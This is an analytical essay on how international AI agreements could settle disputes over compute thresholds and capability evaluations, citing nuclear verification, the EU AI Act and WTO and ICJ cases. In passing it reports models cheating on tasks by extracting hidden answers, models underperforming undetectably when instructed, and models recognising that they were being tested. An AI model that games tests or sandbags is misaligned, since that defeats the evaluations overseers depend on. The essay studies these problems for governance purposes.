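In 1988 the two governments tried a more direct method, the Joint Verification Experiment. American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear explosion in Kazakhstan at close range, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. The American team put a cable in a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened indicated the yield. Seismologists could then compare the distant signal with a close-range measurement from the disputed site. Soviet scientists also published the yields of some older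 tests in 1989, which gave seismologists more points for calibration. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) used the seismic record to estimate the size of 96 explosions at Shagan River, going back to 1965.

The governments signed a new verification protocol in 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December that year. According to the Arms Control Association, verification relied on close-range measurements of the shock wave, seismic monitoring and on-site inspection.

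No court or commission ruled on the American charges. The dispute lost its importance once both sides had measured the same explosions by methods that both accepted. Scientists outside government had offered a plausible answer several years earlier, but it did not end the dispute, probably because the officials making the accusation had no part in producing it. Politics also mattered a lot, because a Soviet leadership less interested in better relations would have been very unlikely to let American scientists drill next to a nuclear bomb.

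A and B could run a similar experiment at much lower cost. A's inspectors could bring a training job of known size to B's data centre, run it on the same 1,000 chips for a few hours and record the utilisation and power consumption. This would narrow the range between 35% and 40%, provided that the test job resembled the laboratory's own code. The comparison with nuclear testing is limited because seismic stations around the world record a large explosion whether or not its owner cooperates, but a training run sends out no such signal. The total for a training run also depends on the counting rules, whereas a nuclear yield is a physical quantity that does not.

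### A tolerance for small breaches

The two governments also reached an understanding about accidental breaches, which is reproduced in the treaty history posted by the Federation of American Scientists. Because designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly, one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as a violation. They would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations about them. A US State Department record shows that Washington instructed its ambassador to confirm these points with the Soviets. The same instructions called for a review of the US testing programme to make excessive yields less likely.

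The understanding allows for prediction errors by the state conducting the test, but not for measurement errors by the state monitoring it, which caused most of the trouble. An AI agreement would need to put more emphasis on measurement errors. A laboratory can count operations during training and stop before the limit, so it has little excuse for an accidental overrun. A foreign inspector with incomplete logs would find it much harder to determine the total.

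The MIRI draft takes its cap from the treaty, but its articles on training have no similar allowance. A state that discovers a run over the limit must report and halt it, and the run can resume only if the agreement's technical body approves. As in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, even a slight unauthorised excess counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. The rule seems too strict for a limit this low, because an excess of 2% would add very little danger. The drafters mention that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model already in public use, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, three times the limit.

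### The European Union's procedure

The European Union has a working legal procedure for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. It applies to companies, which the AI Act calls providers, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, makes the decision. *Article 51* of the Act sets out the test for "systemic risk", and *Article 52* sets out most of the steps.

1. The provider adds up the computation used to train its model. If the cumulative total exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities", which put it in the systemic-risk class.
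2. The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will.
3. With the notification, the provider may argue that this particular model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
4. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model stays in the class.
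5. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, including one below $10^{25}$ FLOP. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of these provisions, lists criteria such as the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.
6. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model. The alert can prompt a designation but does not oblige the Commission to make one.
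7. After a designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but not for six months, and only with objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission maintains its decision, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.
8. The provider can challenge the decision before the EU's General Court, and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice.

The word "cumulative" deals with the first dispute between A and B. The Act's preamble says the total covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, so the EU would count the computation used to generate machine-written text, which the MIRI definition leaves out. For the model in the table, the EU's method would give at least $1.42 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

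In the third step, a provider can argue about whether its model is dangerous, but not about whether its compute total was calculated correctly. A provider that believes its total is under $10^{25}$ FLOP does not notify the Commission. If the Commission disagrees, it can designate the model anyway, and the provider risks a penalty. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. An implementing regulation, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, requires the Commission to give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before imposing a fine.

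As of early December 2026, no provider appears to have publicly contested a classification. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says the office expected companies to have checked the systemic-risk criteria for themselves.

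The scientific panel is also new. The Commission appointed it in June 2026, and it first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. By then, the panel had contributed to questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment. The Commission's account of the meeting mentions no qualified alert.

The closest test of such a presumption comes from another EU law, the Digital Markets Act. It presumes that online companies above certain sizes are "gatekeepers" with extra duties, but lets them argue that they are exceptions. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, made that argument to the Commission and lost. It then sued in the General Court, which ruled against it about eight months later, in July 2024. ByteDance did not dispute that it exceeded the size thresholds, so the case offers little evidence of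 how judges would handle a disagreement about whether a threshold had been crossed.

The EU's procedure makes the exact compute figure much less important. A model that crosses the threshold remains legal, but its provider takes on additional duties. A provider just above the line can try to show that its model is harmless, and one just below it can still face designation, so neither gains much by disputing a 2% difference in the compute estimate. An international agreement could do the same by having its compute threshold trigger an inspection instead of a prohibition.

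The European Commission's power to designate models would be harder to reproduce in an international agreement. Providers accept the Commission's authority because they want to sell in the EU and because EU courts supervise it. Governments would have to let an international body designate a rival's model, or their own, using a list of broad criteria. They might prefer a rigid numerical threshold despite its faults.

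### Margins, counting rules and the burden of proof

Careful counting rules can prevent some disputes about thresholds. An agreement could fix a conversion rate for each number format and require states to add up every operation in any training that shaped the final model, including repeated calculations. That would settle all the arguments in the table, though new training methods would eventually create others. The Commission has already faced the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. Paul, Weiss, a law firm, notes that the Commission's guidelines offer indicative criteria but no exhaustive method.

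The simplest margin of error is a fixed tolerance. If the agreement ignored excesses of up to 5%, B's total of $1.02 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP would be acceptable. But laboratories would soon plan for $1.05 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and A and B would have the same argument about that figure. A tolerance helps mainly when it is hard to exploit, as in the test ban understanding, which excused only unintended breaches and at most two a year.

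Another kind of margin accounts for measurement uncertainty. Suppose an inspector's estimate could be wrong by 20% in either direction. If the agreement recognised a breach only when the whole range was above the limit, the central estimate would have to exceed $1.25 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. If it cleared a state only when the whole range was below the limit, the central estimate would have to be under about $0.83 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Estimates in between would leave the question undecided. Better instruments would narrow this gap but not eliminate it.

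For cases in the undecided zone, the agreement needs a burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and a standard of proof, which sets how sure the decision-maker must be. In the hardware example, suppose the inspector thinks that every utilisation between 35% and 40% is equally likely. The dividing line is 39%, so the chance that B broke the limit is about 20%. B wins if A has to show that a breach is more likely than not, but loses on the same evidence if B has to prove its innocence to a high standard.

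There is a good argument for putting at least part of the burden of proof on B, which controls the data centre and the logs. If inconclusive evidence always favoured the accused, B would benefit from keeping poor records. The International Court of Justice took a middle course in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships. It held that Albania's control of its waters did not shift the burden of proof, but that Britain could rely more freely on inference because it had so little access to direct evidence. A tribunal on AI could likewise draw unfavourable conclusions from missing logs without presuming guilt.

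B can also fairly object that proving the size of a training run may mean revealing the model's design. If B must answer every suspicion, A could make accusations just to obtain that information. Requiring A to present some credible evidence first would reduce this risk, as would letting B show its logs to a neutral engineer instead of to A's government.

The burden of proof lets a tribunal decide a case without establishing what happened. That is tolerable when the penalty is an additional inspection, but when it could be the destruction of a data centre, a government that lost a close case on the burden of proof alone would have little reason to accept the result.

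### Why capability thresholds are harder

Scher and colleagues would prefer a capability threshold, but they chose one based on computation because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. A laboratory can calculate in advance whether a training run will exceed $10^{24}$ FLOP, and cancel it if so. Under a capability threshold, it might learn that it had broken the agreement only after it had trained a dangerous model.

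The total compute used to train a model is also fixed once training ends, but a better prompt or a new tool can make the model more capable afterwards. B could honestly certify in March that a model was below a capability threshold, and the model could cross it by June without any change to its parameters. An agreement would have to specify whether that was a breach and which party had committed it.

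The thresholds are difficult to define. The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever a company releases a better one. Article 51 calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" but doesn't name them. The European Commission (2025) has published a series of outside studies on the subject, including a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities. For now the Act relies largely on the presumption that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP has such capabilities.

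Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers still partly define compliance and frontier safety by their own criteria. They decide what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose that they made these choices. The paper covers one regulator and the companies it supervises. The problem would be worse between A and B, since each government might adopt its own laboratories' criteria and then find that their models passed.

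Margins and calibration help less here than they do with computation. The American and Soviet teams could expect their instruments to agree, within some error, because they were measuring the same explosion. Two teams that test a model with different harnesses are measuring different things, so their results can differ without either team making a mistake. If A's team gets the model to perform a dangerous task, that is strong evidence that the model has the ability. If B's team cannot get it to do so, the model may lack the ability, or the team may not have tried hard enough. A tribunal would have to decide whether B's evaluation was adequate before it could say whether the model was below the threshold.

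## Deciding whether an evaluation was adequate

State A objected that state B's evaluators had tested the model without tools. A government could raise several other objections to an evaluation, and AI companies and outside testers encountered all of them in 2026.

### Grounds for a challenge

The broadest objection is weak elicitation, meaning that the evaluators did too little to get the model to show what it can do. Elicitation includes writing good prompts, allowing plenty of attempts and giving the model time to reason. Evaluators who do it poorly record a low score. A company selling a model usually wants a high score, but a government accused of letting a model cross a capability threshold wants a low one, so its evaluators would have little reason to try hard.

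Scholefield and colleagues describe Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model might answer questions about biology and still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. But failing a test is weaker evidence of safety if the evaluators did a poor job of eliciting the model's abilities.

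A test may also contain too few tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, describes a test in which the model broke into 10 of 22 pieces of software, or 45%. If those 22 were a random sample of such software, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 65%. With 220 targets and the same success rate, the range would shrink to about 39% to 52%. Only the larger test would therefore give good evidence that the model was below a threshold of 60%.

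B would be more likely to complain about contamination, which raises scores. A test is contaminated if the model's training data included the answers or something close to them. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript code, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that to attack the software.

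Testers can also give answers away by accident. OpenAI retired a biology test in which the model had to pick proteins that would bind to a target. The testers did not tell the model that only one of the five candidates was right, but some unfinished versions of the model worked this out from a variable on the test computer whose name included "single_true".

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would elsewhere. Apollo Research, an outside organisation, had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about the model either way. Tests of ability have a related problem. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without detection when instructed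 to, so a government that wanted a low score could give that instruction.

Finally, A could object that the evaluator was not independent. METR (2026), a research nonprofit, tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR attached a similar notice to its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In a treaty dispute, A could cite such an arrangement to challenge the evaluation without finding an error in the test.

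### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that players must learn without instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI objected to the benchmark's official harness. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to keep working out the game from scratch. When OpenAI changed both settings and reran the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

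A government could learn from this challenge, in which OpenAI identified two settings, explained how each lowered the score and ran an experiment to show the difference. This evidence gives a reviewer much more to assess than a mere assertion that the harness was weak.

The benchmark's operator, ARC Prize, tested Astra with two harnesses in September. In the standard one, the model decides which notes to carry forward. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

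| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. The harnesses differ by 36 points at the maximum setting and by about 80 at the low setting.

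ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, so nobody has to choose between them. If an agreement set a threshold of, say, 80% on such a test, a treaty body would have to choose, because Astra would be below the threshold with one harness and above it with the other. Neither figure is in doubt, so the judges would have to decide what the agreement means by a model's score.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the adapter to measure how well a model performs with features its maker designed for it. Governments worried about misuse would care more about the adapter score, because a criminal wouldn't choose the weaker harness. Any developer can use the adapter's features, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. A judge who followed the purpose of the threshold would therefore probably use the adapter score, which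 is higher.

That reasoning has no obvious limit. TNW also reports that the chipmaker Nvidia built a harness that took another model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.2% to clearing every level. If B had to anticipate every harness anyone might build, it could never certify a model as below the threshold. An agreement would need to set a limit, such as what a competent team could get the model to do in a month on a fixed budget.

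### Three ways to count cheating

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was hard to measure because METR detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

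METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it discards the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

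A judge would have to decide whether a model that cheats has shown the ability being tested. Stealing the answer to a long programming task doesn't show that a model could do the programming, which is a reason to count the attempt as a failure. But a government worried about AI systems escaping human control might find the theft more alarming than the programming. The answer depends on why the agreement limits time horizons. Discarding the attempts leaves METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, though it otherwise seems a fair compromise.

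METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's highest risk level for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but in a dispute A would point out that the main measurement had failed and that some of the remaining evidence came from OpenAI, whose model was under suspicion.

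### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

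On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached it.

In August, a judge would have had to decide whether a possibility was enough to trigger any duties. OpenAI acted as if it was, tightening security around Astra and pausing internal work that did not meet the stricter rules. An agreement could similarly require precautions on reasonable suspicion and reserve heavier duties for a definite finding. Without such a rule, a judge might have no basis for ordering anything until the tests were complete.

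By September, the question was whether Astra met the criteria. Because of the contamination, OpenAI had built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public more recently, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's experts also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, and it broke into both.

If Astra had been B's model, B could still have reasonably argued that it was below the threshold. OpenAI's experts described attacks on one browser and one operating system, but the first criterion requires "many" systems. According to OpenAI, the first successful browser attack came after 29 hours and was on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

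A could reply that Astra adapted its attack to the browser's official release in another 12 hours. Irregular also saw Astra exploit previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. A judge would have to find out whether OpenAI and Irregular meant the same thing by "hardened". The public record does not show whether they did, because OpenAI withheld the products' names and configurations to protect systems that might still have the flaws.

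OpenAI's finding is more believable because it was about the company's own model and led the company to accept extra restrictions. A state institute assessing its own country's best laboratory might be less forthcoming.

### How international bodies have reviewed science

International judges have reviewed governments' scientific work before. In the best-known trade dispute, the United States and Canada went to the World Trade Organization (WTO) to challenge the European Union's ban on beef from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. WTO rules let a state choose how much protection it wants, but require it to base a health measure on a risk assessment.

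In *EC–Hormones* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from its panels, required an "objective assessment" of the facts, rejecting both a completely fresh review and total deference to the government. It also required a rational relationship between the EU's ban on meat from hormone-treated cattle and the risk assessment. A government could rely on a minority scientific opinion if it came from a qualified and respected source. The EU lost mainly because its studies dealt with the hormones' general cancer risk and did not examine residues in the meat.

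The same reasoning would help A if B had tested the wrong thing. If the threshold concerns a model's ability to coach an untrained person through making a virus, a multiple-choice biology exam is not specific enough, however carefully B's evaluators ran it.

The EU commissioned more studies and kept the ban in a revised form. The United States and Canada kept their retaliatory trade measures, and the EU challenged those. In *Continued Suspension* (2008), the Appellate Body held that a panel should not decide whether a risk assessment was correct. The panel should ask whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" supported it. It had to:

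1. identify the scientific basis for the measure;
2. check that it came from a respected and qualified source, even if most scientists disagreed;
3. check that the reasoning was objective and coherent, so that the evidence supported the conclusions;
4. decide whether the results sufficiently warranted the measure.

The panel had gone too far, because it had compared its experts' opinions and adopted the ones it found most convincing.

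The Appellate Body also found that the panel had denied the EU a fair process through its choice of experts. Two of its experts had taken part in evaluations of the hormones by an international committee on food additives. The EU's new risk assessment disagreed with that committee, so the panel was asking the two scientists to assess criticism of their own work. The Appellate Body did not suggest that either had acted in bad faith. It could not complete the analysis itself, so it left open whether the revised ban complied with WTO rules.

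This ruling would make appointments difficult for an AI tribunal, because few organisations can test the most advanced models. Apollo, Irregular, the UK AI Security Institute and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested Astra for OpenAI. In a dispute over those tests, a tribunal could not safely appoint anyone who had worked on them. It might also have to exclude people who had designed a rival test.

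The ICJ faced a similar problem in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The international whaling convention lets a state issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Under a programme called JARPA II, Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Australia argued that the programme was commercial whaling presented as research.

The Court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. It accepted that JARPA II could broadly count as scientific research and declined to settle disagreements about scientific policy. But it found that Japan had barely considered methods that did not kill whales and had not properly explained its sample sizes. Japan's own expert witness conceded that Japanese scientists had not always been clear about how they calculated those sizes. Actual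 catches were far below the targets, yet Japan claimed the research was still achieving its aims. The Court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them.

A tribunal could examine an AI evaluation in much the same way. Suppose B's institute said it wanted to find out whether criminals could misuse the model, but gave the model no tools and only one attempt. The judges could find that the design did not fit the aim without deciding how dangerous the model was. But an institute could get around this by choosing an aim that its test was bound to meet, such as measuring performance without tools, so the agreement would have to state the aim for every evaluator.

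### Three standards of review

Suppose an agreement forbids the release of any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. B's institute gets the same results METR got for GPT-5.6 Sol, counts cheating as failure, reports 11.3 hours and clears the model. A challenges the decision.

If the tribunal decided the question afresh, it would work out the time horizon itself. It would choose how to count cheating and would probably need access to the model and some new tasks. The outcome would depend less on B's honesty than under the other standards, but B would have to give outsiders access to one of its most valuable secrets. The tribunal would also in effect become another testing organisation, using the same immature methods. If it had only the original data, it would have to conclude that nobody knew the time horizon, and the burden of proof would decide the case.

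Under a **reasonableness** standard, the tribunal would ask whether a competent institute could have reached this conclusion on this evidence. It would readily accept counting cheating as failure, since that is METR's standard method and there are good reasons for it. It would not accept the decision to clear the model, because the confidence interval extends to 40 hours, well above the limit, and METR itself considered the estimate unreliable. A would win without the tribunal ruling on what the time horizon was, and B's institute would have to test the model again or find better evidence.

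If the tribunal reviewed only procedure, it would check whether the institute had followed the required steps, such as disclosing its methods, recording the cheating and letting A comment. If the institute had followed them, B would win even though the evidence did not support the clearance. If the laboratory had a right to approve the report, as OpenAI did with METR's, B could lose even if the conclusion was correct.

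Checking procedure takes few resources, exposes few secrets, and would discourage some bad practices that already occur. TNW reports that the magazine Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. One of them, the model's hallucination rate, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card did not even give the number of questions in OpenAI's internal hallucination test. A tribunal cannot review a result if it doesn't know which version counts or how many questions the test contained.

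Reasonableness is probably the best general standard, because it lets judges reject an unsupported conclusion without doing the evaluation themselves. But in an AI dispute, the government under review usually wants to release a model or keep training it, so deferring to that government favours the riskier choice. This bias can be easy to miss in the hormones cases, where deference favoured caution because the government under review wanted a stricter rule. If competent people could defend either harness in the ARC-AGI-3 case, B could choose the one with the lower score and win. An agreement could correct for this by requiring evaluators to use the strongest elicitation reasonably available, or by allowing a fresh decision when a mistake could be catastrophic.

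### Whether judges can assess the science

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over river pollution, ICJ Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma objected that the Court could not adequately weigh complex scientific evidence on its own. They criticised it for relying on the parties' material when it could have appointed experts.

AI evaluations may be harder to judge than river pollution because the methods change so fast that even specialists struggle to keep up. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the tests. It also found that the public grading software for a cybersecurity test could not reliably identify the cause of a flaw. If a leading laboratory makes such mistakes with its own model, a panel of lawyers could easily miss them.

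The objection is weaker for questions that need little science. A judge can understand that a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours includes 24, or that a company had the right to approve a report about its own model. In the whaling case, the Court relied largely on Japan's own research plans and the testimony of the parties' experts.

The ICJ has used its power to appoint experts on technical questions. In the Corfu Channel case, it sent naval experts to the Albanian coast to find out whether lookouts could have seen ships laying mines. An AI tribunal could send engineers to B's data centre to rerun a disputed test with the model's reasoning preserved. Both governments should see the experts' report and be able to answer it. Otherwise the experts would in effect decide the case in private, and neither side could correct their mistakes.

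Experts can also sit with the judges. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a court or tribunal may appoint two or more scientific or technical experts, who take part without a vote. In the central division of Europe's Unified Patent Court, panels normally have two legal judges and a technically qualified judge with a full vote. An AI tribunal with a technically qualified judge would be less likely to overlook a flawed test harness, although it would still have to find someone with no stake in the test.

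The questions put to experts matter as much as which experts are chosen. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a council of experts that would decide when states could relax a limit on AI. Governments might reject the council's overall judgement because they care about different risks or are more or less cautious, and they might see the arrangement as a loss of sovereignty. Finke suggests asking the council more specific questions. In a dispute over an evaluation, "Did the harness discard the model's reasoning?" is a better question for an expert than "Is the model dangerous?", because two engineers from rival countries could check the answer.

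States could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing in advance on a testing protocol that specifies the tools, the number of attempts, the budget and how to count cheating. Scholefield and colleagues explain that Righetti recommends starting from a result that would persuade policymakers and working backwards to a practical test. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon.

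Protocols go out of date, however. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that METR's standard method no longer gave a reliable answer. OpenAI retired several of its own tests because newer models did too well for the scores to be informative. A laboratory that knew a test in detail could also train its model to do badly on it.

A more durable protocol might let each government choose a harness and use the higher of the two scores. Government B's evaluators would run government A's harness inside a secure facility, with neutral observers, so that A never received the model. This would settle a dispute like the one over ARC-AGI-3. It would not resolve a disagreement over METR's three time horizons, which all came from the same harness.

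## Decision by the two leading powers

When governments disagree about how to apply a counting rule or testing protocol, someone has to decide. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues gives that job to the governments with the most advanced laboratories, through an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The Council can grow, but MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of those two countries.

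### The steps of a complaint

Suppose a government suspects that a laboratory in another member state has trained a model above the limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP. Under Articles X and XI, its complaint would follow nearly the same steps as in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the book version of this draft:

| Step | Time limit | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging the complaint | 36 hours | The accused state |
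| Answering it | 5 days | The accused state |
| Referring it to the Council | None | The complaining state |
| Approving a challenge inspection | None | The Council, by consensus |
| Admitting the inspectors | 24 hours after the Council calls for the inspection | The accused state |
| Deciding whether there was a violation | None | The Council |
| Choosing a remedy | None | The Council |

The time limits apply only to the accused state, not to the Council. Scher and colleagues hope the procedure is fast enough for governments to wait for a ruling before they use force, but without a deadline, a ruling could take a week or a year. In the book version, the council votes if it cannot agree on a technical change within 24 hours, but neither draft applies that rule to an alleged violation.

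The accused state has some control over a challenge inspection even after the Council approves it, because the accused and requesting states must both accept the inspectors. The technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent last-minute objections. While the accused state prepares to open the site, officials from another member can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. That would make it hard to drive away a rack of chips, but a laboratory could still delete its training logs in minutes. No state has to accept more than twenty such inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

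The Council can also ask the technical body to compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. This is closer to conciliation than to adjudication. It may be the most useful part of the procedure, because a government could correct a mistake without publicly losing a dispute.

If the Council finds a violation, it has the same remedies as the council in the book version, from extra monitoring to recommending protective actions such as military strikes. The drafters' commentary suggests that the Council could take its recommendations to the UN, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's council can. However, the United States and China would each have a veto again in the Security Council.

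### Who could block a finding

The draft requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions but does not define "proactive". A lawyer might argue that a finding responds to a complaint, so it is not proactive and does not need consensus. This would make no difference while the Council has two members, because a majority would still require both of them.

If the United States or China accused the other, the accused could refuse to approve an inspection and then refuse to join in a finding. None of the articles on the Council, inspections, disputes or protective actions requires an accused member to abstain. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement. Copying that rule would not work in a council of two, because the accuser would decide alone if only the accused abstained,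 and nobody could vote if both did.

A smaller state that accused China would be in a weaker position than the United States making the same accusation. It could file the complaint and ask for an inspection, but China could block both the inspection and a finding. It would also have less evidence, because the technical body must give the United States and China everything it learns, while the Council would give a complaining state only what the Council considered appropriate. The smaller state could join the Council's debate only if the Council invited it, and China could presumably block the invitation.

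The procedure has force when one of the two powers accuses a smaller state, which has no vote. If the United States accused such a state, American officials might have gathered the evidence, and the American government would cast one of the two votes on the finding and on the penalty. The smaller state's main protection would be China's vote. China would probably block a finding against an ally, but it might trade its vote on any other state for an American concession.

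According to MIRI's summary, the Council may serve as a "neutral arbitrator". It could be neutral in a dispute between two smaller states in which neither power had a stake, but it is hard to see how it could be in a dispute over an American or Chinese laboratory.

The book version would produce different results because its council has fifteen members and decides by majority. If all fifteen voted, an inspection or a finding would need eight votes.

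| Accusation | MIRI draft, two members | Book version, fifteen members |
|---|---|---|
| The United States accuses China | China can block it | China can defeat it only if seven other members also vote no |
| A smaller state accuses China | China can block it, and the accuser has no vote | The same as above, and the accuser votes only if it holds an elected seat |
| The United States accuses a smaller state | The finding needs both powers' consent | The finding needs eight votes, and the accused votes only if it holds an elected seat |

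A quorum is ten of the fifteen members. The book version does not specify whether a majority means a majority of all members or only of those present. If it means those present and only ten attend, the votes of six governments might be enough to require a nuclear power to surrender its chips.

The book version also differs in who receives information about training runs. Its agency would keep the details of declared runs to itself unless it concluded that a run was illegal, and would then give every member enough information to check that conclusion. This seems fairer to smaller states, but the American and Chinese governments would have to trust an international agency to tell them about each other's laboratories, which the MIRI draft does not require.

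### What happens in a deadlock

When two powers judge a dispute and each has a veto, a deadlock favors the party that benefits from inaction, which in the MIRI draft is not always the accused.

A run above $10^{22}$ FLOP needs approval from inspectors representing both the United States and China. A Chinese inspector who thinks an American laboratory has miscounted its operations can refuse to sign, and the run does not start. In the book version, by contrast, a run can go ahead if the agency has not responded within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period.

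Once a run is under way, the advantage shifts to the laboratory's government. The technical body can pause a run, or a whole class of runs, without the Council's permission if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour. A pause could therefore serve as a quick interim measure while experts examined the model. But each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States could cancel a pause on an American run, and a smaller state would need only one of the two powers to cancel a pause on its behalf.

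The veto has the opposite effect once a state has halted a run for exceeding the limit, because either power could block the approval needed to resume it. The Director-General, who heads the technical body, can make emergency changes to the thresholds, but these lapse after thirty days unless both powers accept them.

Under these rules, American and Chinese inspectors could stop a training run that the other country had declared, but they could not enter a site where they merely suspected secret training. The draft relies on intelligence to detect secret runs. Because each power would operate its own verification programme and draw its own conclusions, a Council finding would mostly confirm what the two governments already believed.

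The Director-General would have some protection from pressure, because dismissal presumably requires both powers to agree. But a second four-year term would also need both powers' support, so a Director-General who wanted one might hesitate to pause a run in either country.

### Review after an attack

An accuser that could not get a finding of a violation might use force. Both drafts allow force on "credible evidence", and the Council reviews only afterwards whether it was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. For example, China could block a finding that one of its data centres was breaking the agreement. If the United States then bombed the data centre, it could block a finding that the attack was unjustified.

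Members also promise not to retaliate against "measured" protective actions. After an attack, China would say that the bombing was not measured and that China was therefore free to respond. Only the Council could decide whether the promise applied, and the Council would be deadlocked. The attacker must at least publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, which other governments could then judge.

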